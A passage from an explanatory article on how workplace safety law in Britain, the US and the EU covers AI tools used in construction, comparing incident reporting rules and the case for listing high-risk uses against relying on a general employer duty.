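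This duty covers all five functions on the building project. If an engineer can check a beam's bending moment by hand in about a minute, an employer would struggle to argue that the check was too expensive. It is harder to decide how many test questions a contractor should put to a chatbot before letting staff use it for drawings. HSE acknowledges that benchmarks for AI are still developing and wants companies eventually to manage AI like any other risk.

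HSE's programme for 2026/27 should help with this. Besides the new guidance on how the law applies to AI, it plans to work with industry on pesticide sprayers that use AI to find their targets, and to explore an innovation hub where companies could try new technology. HSE will also contribute to a government review of product safety law that covers AI.

A less noticeable project may matter more for language models: HSE and the Department for Business and Trade plan to label a sample of HSE's guidance in a standard, machine-readable way, so that businesses can build it into their software and keep it up to date. A chatbot connected to this source would be less likely to quote an outdated limit, but it could still apply a current limit to the wrong kind of scaffold.

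### American law without an AI standard

In the United States, OSHA doesn't appear to have a workplace safety standard specifically for AI, and its standards usually take years to write. Its existing rules apply however an employer reaches a decision. For example, a scaffold must meet the same load rule whether an engineer, a spreadsheet or a chatbot did the calculation, and an employer whose scaffold is too weak can't use a software error as a defense.

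Where no specific standard applies, OSHA can use the general duty clause of a 1970 law. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA also has to show a feasible way to reduce the hazard. In most construction cases, the hazard would be a fall or a cave-in, which the industry has long recognised, although an employer might argue that nobody had recognised the new kind of AI error involved.

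These duties fall on the employer. The developer of a general chatbot usually doesn't employ the people on the site, so OSHA has little power over how the developer tests the model. Injured workers may be able to sue the developer, but only after an accident.

Samsami found no mention of AI or drones in the national standards for bridge inspection. The standards do require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and to take an active part throughout the inspection. Software can therefore suggest a rating for a cracked girder, but it can't replace the team leader. This requirement protects against some AI errors, provided the team leader examines the girder before accepting the rating.

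### Whether anyone has to record AI's role in an accident

In Britain, employers must report work-related deaths, certain serious injuries, injuries that keep someone from their normal work for more than seven days, and dangerous events such as the collapse of a crane. The rules don't require them to state whether AI produced the plan or calculation that people followed. American employers have to describe what the worker was doing, what happened and which object or substance caused the injury. They can mention AI in that description, but there is no question about it.

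HSE plans to consult the public in 2026/27 on changing the British reporting rules, including what people want from a digital reporting service. Its outline of the consultation doesn't mention AI. This would be a good opportunity to add a question about it, because a digital form can show follow-up questions only to people whose first answer makes them relevant.

Deaths alone would probably be too few to reveal a pattern, but employers also report roughly 60,000 non-fatal injuries a year across all industries. If AI had contributed to a hypothetical 0.5% of those, there would be about 300 cases to study. Employers should be asked on the reporting form who or what produced the instructions the worker followed. If the only question is "Was AI involved?", an employer may answer no because they don't know that a subcontractor used a chatbot.

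The AI Act comes closer to requiring such a record. Once its high-risk duties apply, a provider that learns of a serious incident linked to its system must report it to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. The reporting duty wouldn't cover the scaffold calculator or the risk assessment, because neither is high-risk. The Commission has to include similar duties in the new rules for machinery.

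A broader record is possible, and there is a precedent in transport. In 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, including some where the system had switched off just before the impact. A car can log which system was driving, but a printed method statement has no record of which system was used to write it unless the company adds one.

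### Attempts to compare sectors

Lawmakers combined threats to rights with threats to life in the AI Act's list without ranking them, though the list is sometimes treated as a ranking of the most dangerous uses. Samsami objects that, in the bridge example, the functions outside the high-risk class include structural assessment, which a civil engineer would probably name as the most safety-critical.

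The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering safety charity, commissioned a broader review, *The AI Safety Paradox*. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) analysed 333 sources, including journal papers, news reports and social media posts, after a search limited to 20 days. They grouped the evidence under critical infrastructure, worker safety and environmental safety. They aimed to find themes for a later review, so they didn't score sectors against one another.

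Their main finding is that AI often measurably improves safety but also brings new harms that are harder to measure. For example, a robot may keep someone away from a dangerous machine, but studies in several countries link working with robots to depression. They also conclude that general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure is likely to create risks that current assurance methods can't handle.

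Coldicutt and colleagues count the treatment of people who label training data and the water that data centres use as safety issues, while Samsami looks at the legal position of individual functions on a project. A sector could therefore look safe by one approach and dangerous by the other. The review also notes that AI in engineered systems, such as reactors and aircraft, gets far more scrutiny than consumer or ordinary business software. A chatbot that a foreman uses for engineering work is consumer software, so it gets less scrutiny even though the work is safety-critical.

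Counts of AI uses and death rates don't show where AI errors are most dangerous either, because neither measures how often AI hurts someone. They also don't match, since farming has the highest death rate but isn't among the industries that reported the most uses of AI in HSE's survey. A survey of experts could help if it had separate questions about the number of people an error can reach, the severity of the injury and the chance of catching the error. If experts were asked only which sector is "riskiest", a nuclear engineer thinking of one enormous accident and a site manager thinking of weekly injuries could reasonably give different answers.

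### A list or a general duty

The best argument for a list of high-risk uses is that it can place duties on the developer, which knows the most about the AI. The developer can inspect the model's training data and run thousands of tests, which a small roofing firm can't do. With a list, the developer also knows before the sale what evidence it needs, and an inspector can ask for that evidence before anyone is hurt. Ståhl and Romani similarly argue that responsibility should rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology, not with workers.

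The best argument for a general duty is that it covers uses nobody thought to list. The British duty applied to homemade scaffold calculators as soon as people made them. The EU has already had to amend its definition of a safety component and postpone its duties for listed uses by 16 months. A list can also lead a manager to assume that a tool is safe because it is "not high-risk".

General duties are weakest where the employer lacks the knowledge to carry them out. A duty to assess a chatbot's risks doesn't give a self-employed roofer a way to measure its error rate. The assessment may be just a sentence promising to check the chatbot's answers. Inspectors visit only a small share of workplaces, so they may not find out whether the roofer checks those answers until after someone has fallen.

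The EU already combines the two approaches, since its employers also have a general duty to assess risks. Duties on the manufacturer probably do more good for the crane camera, because the contractor can't see how the AI recognises people. The employer's duty matters more for the risk assessment, because only someone on the site can find the hazard the chatbot left out. The structural check falls between these cases, because the engineer is responsible for the beam, but the developer of the checking tool need not publish how often it passes a weak one.
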